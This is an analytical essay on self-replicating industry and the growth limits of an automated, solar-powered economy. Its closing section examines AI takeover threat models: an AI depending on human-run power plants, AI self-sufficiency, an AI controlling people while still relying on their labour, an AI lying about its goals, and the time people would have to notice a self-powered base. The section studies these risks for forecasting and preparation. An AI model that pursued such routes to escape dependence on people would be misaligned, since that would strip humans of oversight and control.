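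*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes landing equipment that cannot copy itself. Remotely operated robots would use it to make cruder machines from local metal, and these would make better ones over six generations. In its model, 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years grows into 156 tonnes of equipment. With faster manufacturing and 41 tonnes landed, the total reaches 40,000 tonnes.

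The first set of equipment weighs 7.7 tonnes and draws 64 kW, of which eight 3D printers use 40 kW. It makes 4 kg of parts an hour, so each kilogram takes 58 MJ, about a ninth of the energy in the 1980 design. Part of the difference is that the 64 kW excludes heat supplied by mirrors. The metal refinery uses 11 MJ of electricity per kilogram of metal. That is enough for iron but less than half of the thermodynamic minimum for aluminium, so a set that made much aluminium would need considerably more power.

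The set of machines proposed by Metzger and colleagues would probably have the power it needs. It includes a 188 kg machine for making solar cells, with mass, power use and output taken from proposals by Alex Ignatiev, Alexandre Freundlich and their co-authors. This machine would crawl over the lunar surface, melt the soil into glass and deposit a thin film of silicon on it in the natural vacuum. Thin-film panels need no crystals or wafers. Metzger and colleagues plan to make far more cells than the next generation needs, so the cells could perform well below expectations without slowing growth.

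Growth depends mainly on the printers. At the time, commercial machines printed only 0.10 to 0.15 kg an hour, and at that speed a generation could take ten years to build its successor. A 300 kg printer working at 0.1 kg an hour for 70% of the time needs about six months to print its own mass, although the paper gives three. If crude alloys make the copy 2.5 times heavier, printing it takes about 15 months, however much power is available. The paper proposes casting parts in printed moulds to speed this up. Metal printers that melt wire with an electric arc can now deposit several kilograms an hour, but the parts need machining afterwards.

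The printers stop without sunlight. Cutting their working time from 70% to 40% of each lunar month, roughly the difference between a polar peak and the equator, makes the final industry less than a tenth as large.

Earth would supply the first robots and nearly all the early electronics. Lunar factories would make 90% of their electronics in the third generation and all of them by the sixth. If they never made chips, the mass of chips launched from Earth would grow exponentially along with the industry.

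In 1979 the Telefactors Working Group considered making a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon, enough for 500 GW. Freitas and Merkle report that a single 100-tonne factory would need 6,000 years to make them. If the factory and its copies each replicated once a year for ten years, the resulting fleet of about a thousand could finish the work in another six.

### Purity and precision

The main objection to these designs is that they leave out much of the equipment for making very pure materials and very precise parts. The NASA study's figures support this objection. The machines that make ordinary parts weigh between 137 kg and 20.4 tonnes and use between 270 watts and 345 kW. The chip plant weighs 7 tonnes and draws 20 kW, according to Freitas and Merkle. A single lithography machine for the most advanced chips now weighs well over 100 tonnes. Simple chips need much lighter equipment,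 but 7 tonnes is still very little for a plant that has to print circuits and purify its silicon, gases and acids.

The study notes that the list of missing machines and parts stays finite only if making each part requires, on average, less than one new part. If that average is m, the complete factory has 1/(1 − m) times as many parts as the original design. An m of 0.5 doubles the number of parts, while an m of 0.95 multiplies it by 20. Nobody has measured m for a real factory.

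The study proposed designing the factory with fewer elements. A factory made of 18 elements needs 45 kg of lunar soil per kilogram of product, while one made of the 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s needs 2,984 kg. Even at 1 MJ per kilogram of soil, processing that much would take more than five times the seed's whole energy budget. Leaving out exotic elements saves much energy but rules out many of the alloys and chemicals that precise machines now use. The study also found that the first 90% of the material takes only 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram, and suggested importing the rest.

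Lackner and Wendt answered that industry had already tried the individual steps. Reynolds Metals had built a pilot plant that made aluminium with carbon, which worked but cost too much. Lackner and Wendt also wanted simple, expendable robots that could fail without stopping the colony. Their answer is good for track and frames but poor for solar cells and chips, which traces of the wrong metal can ruin. The NASA team preferred acid to carbothermic furnaces partly because acid leaves fewer impurities.

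Metzger and colleagues accept that early lunar metal will be poor and design heavier parts to compensate. A beam can be 2.5 times heavier and still work, but extra mass does not fix a defective transistor. For chips, they expect future robots to build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. These machines are hard to build even on Earth. The most advanced ones come from one company with thousands of suppliers, so the robots would have to reproduce much of that supply chain as well.

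Tests so far have covered only individual steps. Metzger and colleagues cite field trials of excavators and oxygen extraction on Mauna Kea in Hawaii in 2008 and 2010. In 2023 the space company Blue Origin announced that it had made solar cells from simulated lunar soil, using silicon more than 99.999% pure. If the process works outside the laboratory, it resolves the purity objection for solar cells, but not for chips, which need purer silicon.

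Replication has advanced less. The 1980 study proposed that a robot first assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, then make the parts from metal stock, and finally start from raw minerals. RepRap, a 3D printer, can print its own plastic components, but people supply the motors and electronics and assemble the printer. *Are self replicating machines feasible* reports preliminary attempts to print motors and control electronics using only materials found on the Moon, and concludes that self-replicating machines are within reach. In 1995, Lackner and Wendt hoped to start designing prototype auxons within months, but no one has built a colony of them.

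## How fast a fully automated economy could grow

With today's technology, a fully automated economy that reinvested everything could double in about a year on fossil fuels and in about a year and a half on solar or nuclear power. Much lighter solar panels might let the energy supply double in two to eight weeks, but nobody has built such a system, and other industries would then limit growth. Estimates for a whole economy, unlike the designs for replicating factories, can assume that each part is made by some existing industry.

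### Estimates from factories and robots

A 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar makes two rough estimates. One compares the value that US manufacturing adds in a year with the value of its buildings and machines. The ratio in 2022 was about one to two, so the stock would double in about two years if all of that output were new factories and machines. Davidson and Hadshar expect the gains from round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of replacing workers, and better management by AI to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a year or less.

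The other estimate starts from a $100,000 robot. If it works three times as many hours as a person and is twice as productive, its work is worth about $240,000 a year, and it pays for itself in five months. But the robots would also have to build new factories quickly, which raises the doubling time to one or two years. Savings on human planning and design reduce it to about one year. The appendix's conclusion is more cautious, with initial doubling times of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

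Energy enters both estimates only through prices. A factory's value added excludes the electricity it buys, and its capital excludes the power station that supplies it. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, US electricity supply has about $7.60 of capital per dollar of yearly output, while manufacturing has about $2 per dollar of value added. An average over manufacturing therefore leaves out electricity supply, which is one of the slowest parts of the economy to copy.

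Both estimates also assume that all output is reinvested. The economy now reinvests only about 20%, according to one author's reply to readers. At that rate, doubling would take five times as long.

### The objection from solar payback

One reader of Forethought's report objected that a solar-powered factory cannot copy itself faster than its panels generate the energy used to make them. The reader estimated this payback time at one to four years for solar and half a year for wind. Storage and the energy for the factory itself would lengthen the time to years. The objection is sound for today's panels, although an industrial base that reinvests continuously can double in 69% of the payback time.

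Another reader replied that physics does not require a one-year payback time, since duckweed, a small floating plant, doubles in days on sunlight alone. The objector mostly agreed but expected fragility to limit the savings, because a panel that can't survive a windstorm is useless.

A commenter called lorentz manifold questioned the comparison with plants. Duckweed doubles in 1.3 to 4.5 days, but it takes carbon from the air and minerals already dissolved in water, while industry has to break down rock. The commenter also used the energy payback time of solar panels to estimate that of the whole industrial system. Generators must supply as much power as all the other machines use. If both kinds of equipment take similar energy to make and handle similar power per kilogram, the whole system's payback time is about twice that of the panels alone.

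For typical machinery, the commenter lorentz manifold assumes 100 MJ to make each kilogram and 1 to 10 watts per kilogram, and concludes that doubling takes several months to a year, but those inputs give four months to three years. The commenter also notes that much of the energy used to make a solar panel goes into its glass, so thin films could shorten the energy payback time considerably.

### Growth rates from input-output tables

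Binder's method in *The AI Industrial Explosion* tracks purchases between 398 American industries. An economy with one product, a general-purpose machine, illustrates the principle. Suppose 100 machines make 90 new ones a year. Of the new machines, 20 are used up as parts and materials in production, and 10 replace worn-out machines. The remaining 60 are added to the original 100, so the stock grows at a rate of 0.6 per year.

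With 398 products, each industry needs its own mixture of supplies and equipment. The model requires, for every product, that

yearly output = supplies used up + replacements for worn-out equipment + λ × equipment in use

The input-output tables list the supplies each industry uses, and government records of capital list its equipment and how fast that equipment wears out. The model then calculates which mixes of industries let everything grow at the same rate λ without any product running short. The highest such rate is the Von Neumann growth rate.

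In the fastest-growing mix of output, machinery makes up 17% of the total, up from 1.1% in the present American economy, and basic metals make up 6.7%, up from 0.6%. Binder estimates that the United States would take several years to make this shift.

With factories running day and night except for maintenance, the economy grows at 0.85 per year if labour is free and 0.79 if it has to build robots and data centres to replace workers. If the robots and data centres cost ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.46.

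Binder models an economy without fossil fuels by replacing every three units of fuel energy with one unit of electricity, which raises electricity demand by 42%. A single type of generator then supplies the whole grid. The table gives the results before accounting for construction lags.

| Energy supply | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 0.79 | 0.9 |
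| Fossil fuels, with five times the capital for oil and gas | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| Nuclear, 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries, 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries, 2023 costs | 0.37 | 1.9 |

Like Binder's estimate of solar payback time, the model is based on money rather than energy. Powering a desert site overnight would take storage equal to four hours of the panels' full rated output, since four hours of the site's average load would not be enough.

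The solar result agrees fairly well with the worked energy budget. With full reinvestment and no lag, the desert site with batteries would grow at about 0.40 per year. The agreement is only a partial check, because the budget's central figure for panel energy matches Binder's payback time.

The method also gives similar growth rates for other rich countries. If labour is free and factories run as they do now, the rates range from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable. The average is 0.54, the same as the American figure from the same data.

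*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that construction lags and costlier mining reduce the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.59 per year. Allowing for people consuming part of the output lowers the rate to 0.32, which gives a doubling time of 2.2 years. The paper summarises its results as a doubling roughly every year, but this applies only if nearly all output goes into growth.

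### Why many economists expect slower growth

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to yearly growth. Binder replies in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that these forecasts implicitly assume full automation will not happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. This reply is fair if machines can do every necessary job. But if people still have to repair furnaces, for example, growth depends on the number of repairers, even when robots do everything else.

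A critic of Forethought's report made a related point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If part of a process becomes much faster, the remaining part limits the overall speed. The critic expected land, raw materials and capital to become expensive as labour became cheap. Mines are especially slow to open. Exploration and feasibility studies take more than a decade, planning and permits another 1.8 years, and construction 2.6 years.

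The authors answered that their estimate already includes mining, because physical capital can produce ore as well as machines. They also questioned how much of the delay comes from bureaucracy. Even with a three-year wait for new mines, an economy could double every year by starting enough mines to have eight times as many three years later.

In an economy that doubles every year, spreading the spending on a mine evenly over 2.6 years still makes it effectively 2.8 times as expensive, because the same resources could have supported growth elsewhere. In Binder's model, doubling the capital needed for all mining, including oil and gas, lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70, and multiplying it by five lowers the rate to 0.50. Slow mines would therefore delay growth but not prevent it, as long as the economy started with enough known deposits.

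Vasco Grilo, who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder in September 2026, thinks Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The growth rates are limits for an economy that has already automated everything, and they don't include an estimate of whether or when full automation will happen.

### When electricity becomes the slowest industry

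In a later part of his series, Binder calculates a payback time for each industry. This is how long the industry's equipment takes to make as much of the industry's product as is needed to build that equipment again, including what suppliers use. An economy that depends on an industry cannot have a growth rate higher than one divided by that industry's payback time.

| Industry | Payback with today's energy (years) | Payback with solar power (years) |
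|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| Electricity | 0.082 | 1.57 |
| Machine tools | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| Computing | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| **Growth rate of the whole economy (per year)** | **1.15** | **0.48** |

Once the economy runs on solar power, electricity has by far the longest payback time of any industry, which alone limits growth to 0.64 per year. The whole economy grows more slowly because it also has to build everything else.

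These rates are not directly comparable with those from the first part, because the later calculation leaves out equipment that exists only to serve human workers. That helps explain why the rate for today's energy supply rose from 0.79 to 1.15. But the rate for solar power without batteries fell from 0.61 to 0.48, so the solar results depend considerably on how Binder sets up the model.

If energy cost nothing, the growth rate with today's energy supply would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, because machine tools, steel and other capital goods would then limit growth. The growth rate of a solar-powered economy would rise more, from 0.48 to about 1.5 per year, cutting its doubling time from 17 months to between five and six. With today's factories, better solar panels could therefore speed up growth by a factor of about three at most.

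Energy technology may also improve more slowly than robots. Forethought expects the growth rate of robots to double after every one to five doublings in their number, based on how costs have fallen in other industries. At the past rate Fraunhofer ISE calculates, the energy payback time of solar panels halves about once every five doublings of production.

### A solar supply built to last one year

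Binder then works out how little energy robots would need to build a solar power supply that lasts one year instead of 25. Most materials in the design take broadly similar amounts of energy per kilogram to produce, but layers can differ in thickness by a factor of a thousand or more, so the design saves energy mainly by using less material.

The panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, compared with 12.5 kg for a current glass panel. Robots unroll it on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one near-infrared. Aluminium oxide coatings keep out moisture.

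Making a square metre takes 4.1 MJ, about half of it for plastic. At a sunny site that receives an average of 200 watts per square metre, Binder assumes an efficiency of 25% and further losses of 20%. The average output is

200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts per square metre

This is 3.5 MJ a day, so the film repays its energy in about 1.2 days.

Building the equipment to move the power takes more energy than building the panels that collect it. A line that carries 1 GW for 1,000 km needs about 2,900 tonnes of aluminium for the conductors and 13,000 tonnes of steel for the towers. Without storage, the line has to carry the midday peak, which takes two and a half times as much aluminium. At this distance, iron-air batteries therefore shorten the payback time from 12.3 to 10.4 days. Of the 10.4 days, the panels account for 1.8, the batteries for 2.0, and the cables, converters and power line for 6.6.

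The next table shows how distance and storage affect growth if the base reinvests all its output. The doubling times account for the energy needed to build factories.

| Design | Payback (days) | Doubling without lags (days) | Doubling with lags (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories beside the panels, no storage | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Factories beside the panels, with storage | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| Factories 1,000 km away, no storage | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
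| Factories 1,000 km away, with storage | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

In the last design, factories take 44% of the reinvested energy before lags are counted. Aluminium smelting cells, workshops for transmission towers, and plants for silicon power devices account for three-fifths of that share. A base that reinvested only 30% of its output would double in about a month.

### How firm the two-week figure is

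The doubling time would stay short even if the estimate of the energy needed to make a panel were much too low. If the film took ten times as much energy to make, the system with storage and a 1,000 km line would double in about 22 days instead of 13, not counting lags and larger panel factories. If it took a hundred times as much, doubling would take more than four months.

The film's lifetime is unproven. Moisture, heat and light damage perovskites. The record efficiency of 28% for this kind of double cell was set in a laboratory. But a fast-growing base has few old panels to replace. If the film lasted only 20 days, the doubling time would rise from 13 days to about 14, assuming the cables and converters lasted longer. A storm that destroyed half of the film would set the base back by at most about one doubling. Once growth stopped, replacing the film every 20 days would take about 9%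 of the output.

The battery's catalyst is also unproven, but the factories are a larger uncertainty. Binder had Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model made by Anthropic, design the lightest plant for each of 36 processes that could run for a year. Its design for aluminium is a smelting cell that would take 2.6 terajoules to build and make 810 tonnes a year. Making that much aluminium takes about 62 terajoules, so in 16 days the cell would use as much energy as it took to build.

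Binder compared the ten most important processes with the corresponding American industries. Relative to the energy it handles, existing equipment takes one to six times as much energy to build as most of the proposed plants. The main exception is the transport fleet, where the ratio is 19, largely because the proposed vehicles run around the clock. When Binder instead assumed that the factories had as much capital as today's industries, the doubling time rose to 32 days. That calculation also includes suppliers that a simple count of materials leaves out.

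There is less evidence for the construction times, which the AI model also estimated. Its estimates were two to three weeks for most plants and up to five for those with the hottest furnaces. Tesla's Shanghai factory, which Binder cites as an example of current best practice, took 168 days to build. If every factory took that long, the growth equation would give a doubling time of about 32 days even with the light plants, and about eight weeks with factories as heavy as today's.

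Energy supply would therefore allow the economy to double within about two months under fairly cautious assumptions, if something close to the thin panel works. Binder does not claim that the whole economy could grow that fast. He thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but vehicles, robots and chips have longer supply chains, and he has no comparable estimate of how fast their production could grow.

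### Limits on total size

An economy that doubled rapidly would soon reach limits on materials, land and heat. The table uses Binder's figures for the thin-film system and world reserves, in millions of tonnes. The last column gives the average power output at which the system would have used all the reserves.

| Element | Needed for 100 terawatts | Reserves | Output at which reserves run out (terawatts) |
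|---|---|---|---|
| Cesium | 0.31 | 0.19 at most | 60 |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 6.3 | 70 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 6.0 | 480 |
| Copper | 88 | 980 | 1,100 |

The cesium limit is only about four doublings above the world's present electricity use of 3.5 terawatts. Binder expects that designers could find a cesium-free perovskite and that industry could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost. Without recycling, panels that last only a year would make shortages much worse, and keeping 100 terawatts of them running would take more than the world's entire cesium reserves every year.

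Binder expects copper to run short only after solar panels cover most of the land. But covering all the land would take about 5,300 million tonnes of copper, over three times the 1,500 million tonnes of resources he lists alongside the reserves. His conclusion therefore depends on undiscovered deposits or on replacing copper with aluminium.

Forethought argues that shortages of raw materials have never stopped economic growth, because people found substitutes and better ways to mine. A commenter replied that the economy has grown by a factor of only 10,000 to 100,000 in the past 10,000 years. Given that history, it would be surprising if a shortage stopped the economy from growing another tenfold, but not if one stopped it before it grew a thousandfold.

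Solar panels that yield 40 watts per square metre would need 2.5 million square kilometres to supply 100 terawatts, slightly more than the area of Algeria. Covering all the world's land would yield about 6,000 terawatts if all of it were as sunny as Binder's example site. People might well refuse to give up so much land. Another commenter doubted that any rainforest would survive an industrial explosion unless governments charged for environmental damage.

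Sunlight allows a somewhat larger total. Forethought assumes that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, or 10,000 terawatts, could run 100 trillion humanoid robots at 100 watts each, about what a human body uses. Solar panels on land could not supply that much, so some panels would have to float on the sea. At Binder's 1 kW per robot, the number falls to 10 trillion. Neither figure leaves any power for factories.

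Heat would probably become a problem first. Forethought notes that Earth would become uninhabitable if industry produced much more energy than the planet receives from the sun, but serious warming would begin far below that level. A thousand terawatts of nuclear or fusion power would add about 2 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface, roughly half the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels add little heat on dark ground, which already absorbs most sunlight. But bright desert sand reflects over a third of it, so covering sand with panels adds roughly one watt of heat for each watt of electricity.

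A base that started with 1 gigawatt would reach the 6,000-terawatt limit for land after 22 or 23 doublings. This would take about a year at 16 days per doubling, or 34 years at a year and a half per doubling.

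## What the need for power means for AI takeover

Large AI systems run on electricity from power plants that people operate, supply and repair. If an AI system killed those people today, it would lose power, in many places within days or weeks. The need for power is therefore an obstacle to AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against people's wishes. But companies and governments have strong reasons to automate the power supply themselves, and an AI system might take control while still relying on people for the physical work.

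### Dependence as a restraint

In 2022 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. The research group AI Impacts replied in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means transformative AI) that the AI would lose too. Power plants need people to operate them and make their spare parts. AI chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires a handful of specialised companies in different countries. Much of what those companies' engineers know isn't written in any manual.

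AI Impacts argues that even a very capable AI can't be sure it can run a grid or make chips until it has tried. If it killed everyone first, its future would depend on untested skills. Robots with perfect hands wouldn't remove the risk, since people have such hands and still take years to learn a trade. The AI could practise beforehand, but people could notice it making chips or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they could tell whether it was lying about its goals. This is the strongest part of the argument, because it applies even to an AI far more intelligent than any person.

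In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, similarly lists the ability to carry on without human support as one of four things an AI would need to cause human extinction.

The need for power restrains only an AI that cares about its future and understands what it needs to survive. AI Impacts notes that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seek control. But one reader of the post worried about a system that could do great harm without thinking through its own need for maintenance, and compared the outcome to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. Such a system would eventually lose power, but only after doing the harm.

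### What still needs people

Machines already do some of the heaviest work in building a solar farm. Built Robotics sells a machine that drives the steel piles by itself. In 2024 the power company AES introduced Maximo, a robot that lifts panels onto their mounts, and said it could halve installation time. Crews work beside both machines, and people still do most of the cabling, substation work and testing.

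Running a plant is more automated than building one. Operators already run many plants remotely. Robots brush dust off the panels at some desert solar farms, and drones check turbine blades for damage. Repairs are much harder to automate than inspections. American wind farms employ roughly one technician for every 10 to 15 MW of capacity. Wind farms with an average output of 1 GW have about 3 GW of capacity, so they would need about 200 to 300 technicians.

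Nuclear and coal plants need larger crews. An American nuclear plant typically employs 500 to 800 people and brings in hundreds more for refuelling. Coal mining is becoming more automated. In May 2025 the Chinese power company Huaneng began using 100 driverless electric trucks at its Yimin mine in Inner Mongolia.

Plant crews are only a small part of the workforce that AI depends on. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how soon machines could replace the rest. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Lee is a journalist who covers AI and robotics. Cotra guesses today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, counting workers in mines, chip factories and the rest of the supply chain. She would like someone to map the whole chain and track how that number changes.

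Cotra thinks robots lack good control more than good bodies. Binder makes the same argument, noting that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so a machine under competent control can do skilled work. Lee doubts that the bodies are good enough, arguing that a robot isn't worth using if it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor. His objection matters especially for an isolated base, where robots that often break down would add to the repair work they were supposed to do.

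Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs and leave people to do the rest. Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. That may be right about growth, but a power plant that needs a human repairer once a year still depends on people. This dependence would restrain AI systems less as the number of people they needed fell. Cotra points out that AI systems that needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people might be able to rely on coerced or willing helpers.

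### Why people may end the dependence themselves

*The AI apocalypse myth*, a forum post, describes exterminating humanity as "mass suicide" for AI. A reader replied that this is probably true today, but will stop being true if AI-controlled machines can maintain and extend the mines, factories and electrical systems they rely on.

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes AI self-sufficiency as a milestone for forecasters. AI is self-sufficient if AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would need energy closure, as well as the ability to make their own chips and robots. Robots able to run the power plants would have to be in place already, because the AI systems could not run the plants with knowledge alone.

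Cotra thinks AI companies and chip-makers will race to automate their own supply chains as soon as they can. She considers self-sufficient AI possible by about 2031 and more likely than not by 2036. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He bases this partly on sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago but still haven't done so, although they needed no major breakthrough.

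Rivalry adds to the commercial pressure. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview on the subject, writes that whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligent AI would gain enormous economic and military advantages. Binder argues that a ban in one place would move the factories to a neighboring one, and that even an agreement between the United States and China would fail unless they also stopped every other country from building them. He expects that if AI could do all human cognitive work, electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, and robot production would rise to tens of millions within a few years.

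These incentives weaken AI Impacts' point about detection. AI Impacts considers that people might ask an AI to show it can rebuild itself, for example by designing self-replicating spacecraft, and calls this request obviously dangerous. But a request to run one more power station or chip factory looks like ordinary business. An AI could gain most of the skills it needed through paid work, with its customers watching. No single contract would mark when people became unnecessary, and Cotra expects a period in which nobody is sure whether AI is self-sufficient.

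### Control without self-sufficiency

An AI system that needs people for repairs has a strong reason to keep them alive, but not necessarily to leave them in charge. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for important physical tasks. One reader of the AI Impacts post expected a power-hungry AI to keep some people around, possibly for generations, because expanding that way would take the fewest resources.

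Forethought expects an industrial expansion to begin with AI directing human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones and receive instructions as they work. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a whole society this way, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, but he hopes people would refuse. AI Impacts doubts it would work, because the AI would have to win over everyone with the necessary skills, across many countries, which is harder than persuading a few carefully chosen people. Dependence on human labour is therefore a better argument against sudden extinction than against loss of control.

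### Staying on takes less power than growing

A base that only has to keep its computers running can be small. At the 12 kW per server used in the worked budget, 1 GW runs about 83,000 servers. By Binder's estimate of computing needs, these could do the thinking of almost 11 million workers. If each worker's job took a hundred times as much computing, they could still do the thinking of over 100,000.

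Such a base also needs little energy for new equipment. The desert site with batteries would use about 8% of its output to replace its panels every 30 years and its batteries every 20, compared with the 70% it would put into growth. A base that doesn't grow uses less energy and material, but it needs just as many skills, because making even one replacement panel takes the same kinds of factory as making a million.

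It could put off learning some of those skills for years. A solar-powered data centre with its own batteries and suitable inverters needs no fuel. Its chips would probably fail well before its inverters or panels, after the five to seven years given by AI Impacts, but spare chips kept switched off would extend that time.

Cotra and Lee disagree about whether an AI could learn to make chips in that time. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that AI systems may already have learned the work by then, because automating it is profitable, or may learn it by trial and error much faster than people would. Her first reply depends on people having already automated the chip factories, so it supports the view that the danger comes after a long period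 of cooperation.

### Visibility and slow growth

A self-powered base would be hard to hide. At the yields given earlier, a solar supply averaging 1 GW covers about 100 square kilometres, and satellites photograph most of the world's land every few days. Matching the world's current electricity output would take about 350,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Germany.

Power plants are also easy to damage. A solar farm's panels are spread out, so they are hard to destroy all at once, but they depend on power lines and substations, and an isolated base would have to make its own replacements. However, if the base doubled every year, opponents would have to destroy half of it every year to stop its growth.

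Being able to see the base would help only if people also wanted to stop it. If they had built it for profit, they would know where it was but might depend on its electricity and goods. Shutting it down would then mean losing both, and the owners would probably resist. Visibility is therefore a much stronger safeguard against a base that nobody authorised than against one built for profit.

Growth from a small start takes many doublings. World electricity output averages about 3,500 GW, and

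log₂(3,500 ÷ 1) ≈ 11.8

so a 1 GW base needs almost 12 doublings to match it. The table compares this with a base that starts at 100 GW, which needs about five. It uses doubling times from the earlier sections and assumes that each stays constant.

| Doubling time | Years from 1 GW | Years from 100 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (thin solar panels, cautious case) | 2 | 0.9 |
| 1 year | 12 | 5 |
| 1.5 years (whole economy on solar or nuclear power) | 18 | 8 |
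| 2.7 years (desert site with batteries) | 32 | 14 |

If the rest of the world's output grew by 3% a year, a base that doubled yearly would need about six months longer to catch up. For a 1 GW base with today's solar technology, the delay is long enough for people to notice the base and respond. *One does not simply replace the humans*, another forum post, makes the same point about the whole supply chain. It argues that an AI that wanted to survive without people would first have to control every step from mining to final assembly, which takes time, and that cooperating with people would be useful throughout.

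The base would seem less threatening in its early years than it was. After five yearly doublings it would have 32 GW, less than 1% of the world's electricity output. After ten doublings it would have 29%, and it would overtake the rest of the world less than two years later. A government that waited until the base was a large part of the economy would have little time left to act.

A base could also become dangerous long before it matched the world's output, because a country with more of the right weapons can defeat one with a much larger economy. Binder notes that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Cotra, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes a later milestone at which human involvement would only slow down the production of AI, including the building of its power plants. She thinks that by then every country would rely on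 an automated military and AI systems could easily take over if they tried.

Forethought's Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar accept that many routes to AI takeover involve building new physical infrastructure, and conclude that faster industrial growth could bring a takeover sooner. On this view, the time needed to build a power supply is part of the time people have to prepare. Lightweight solar panels or a large starting base would shorten that time. If people automate existing industry, the starting base could be hundreds of gigawatts, and most of the doublings in the calculation would already have happened.

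Cotra also considers a route that needs much less industry. AI systems might direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, perhaps within hours, from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such machines would still need energy, but the payback times of solar farms and reactors would be little help in estimating how fast they could spread. Cotra doesn't think anyone can put a very low probability on this route. Lee thinks it might take decades to develop, even with many highly intelligent AI systems working on it.
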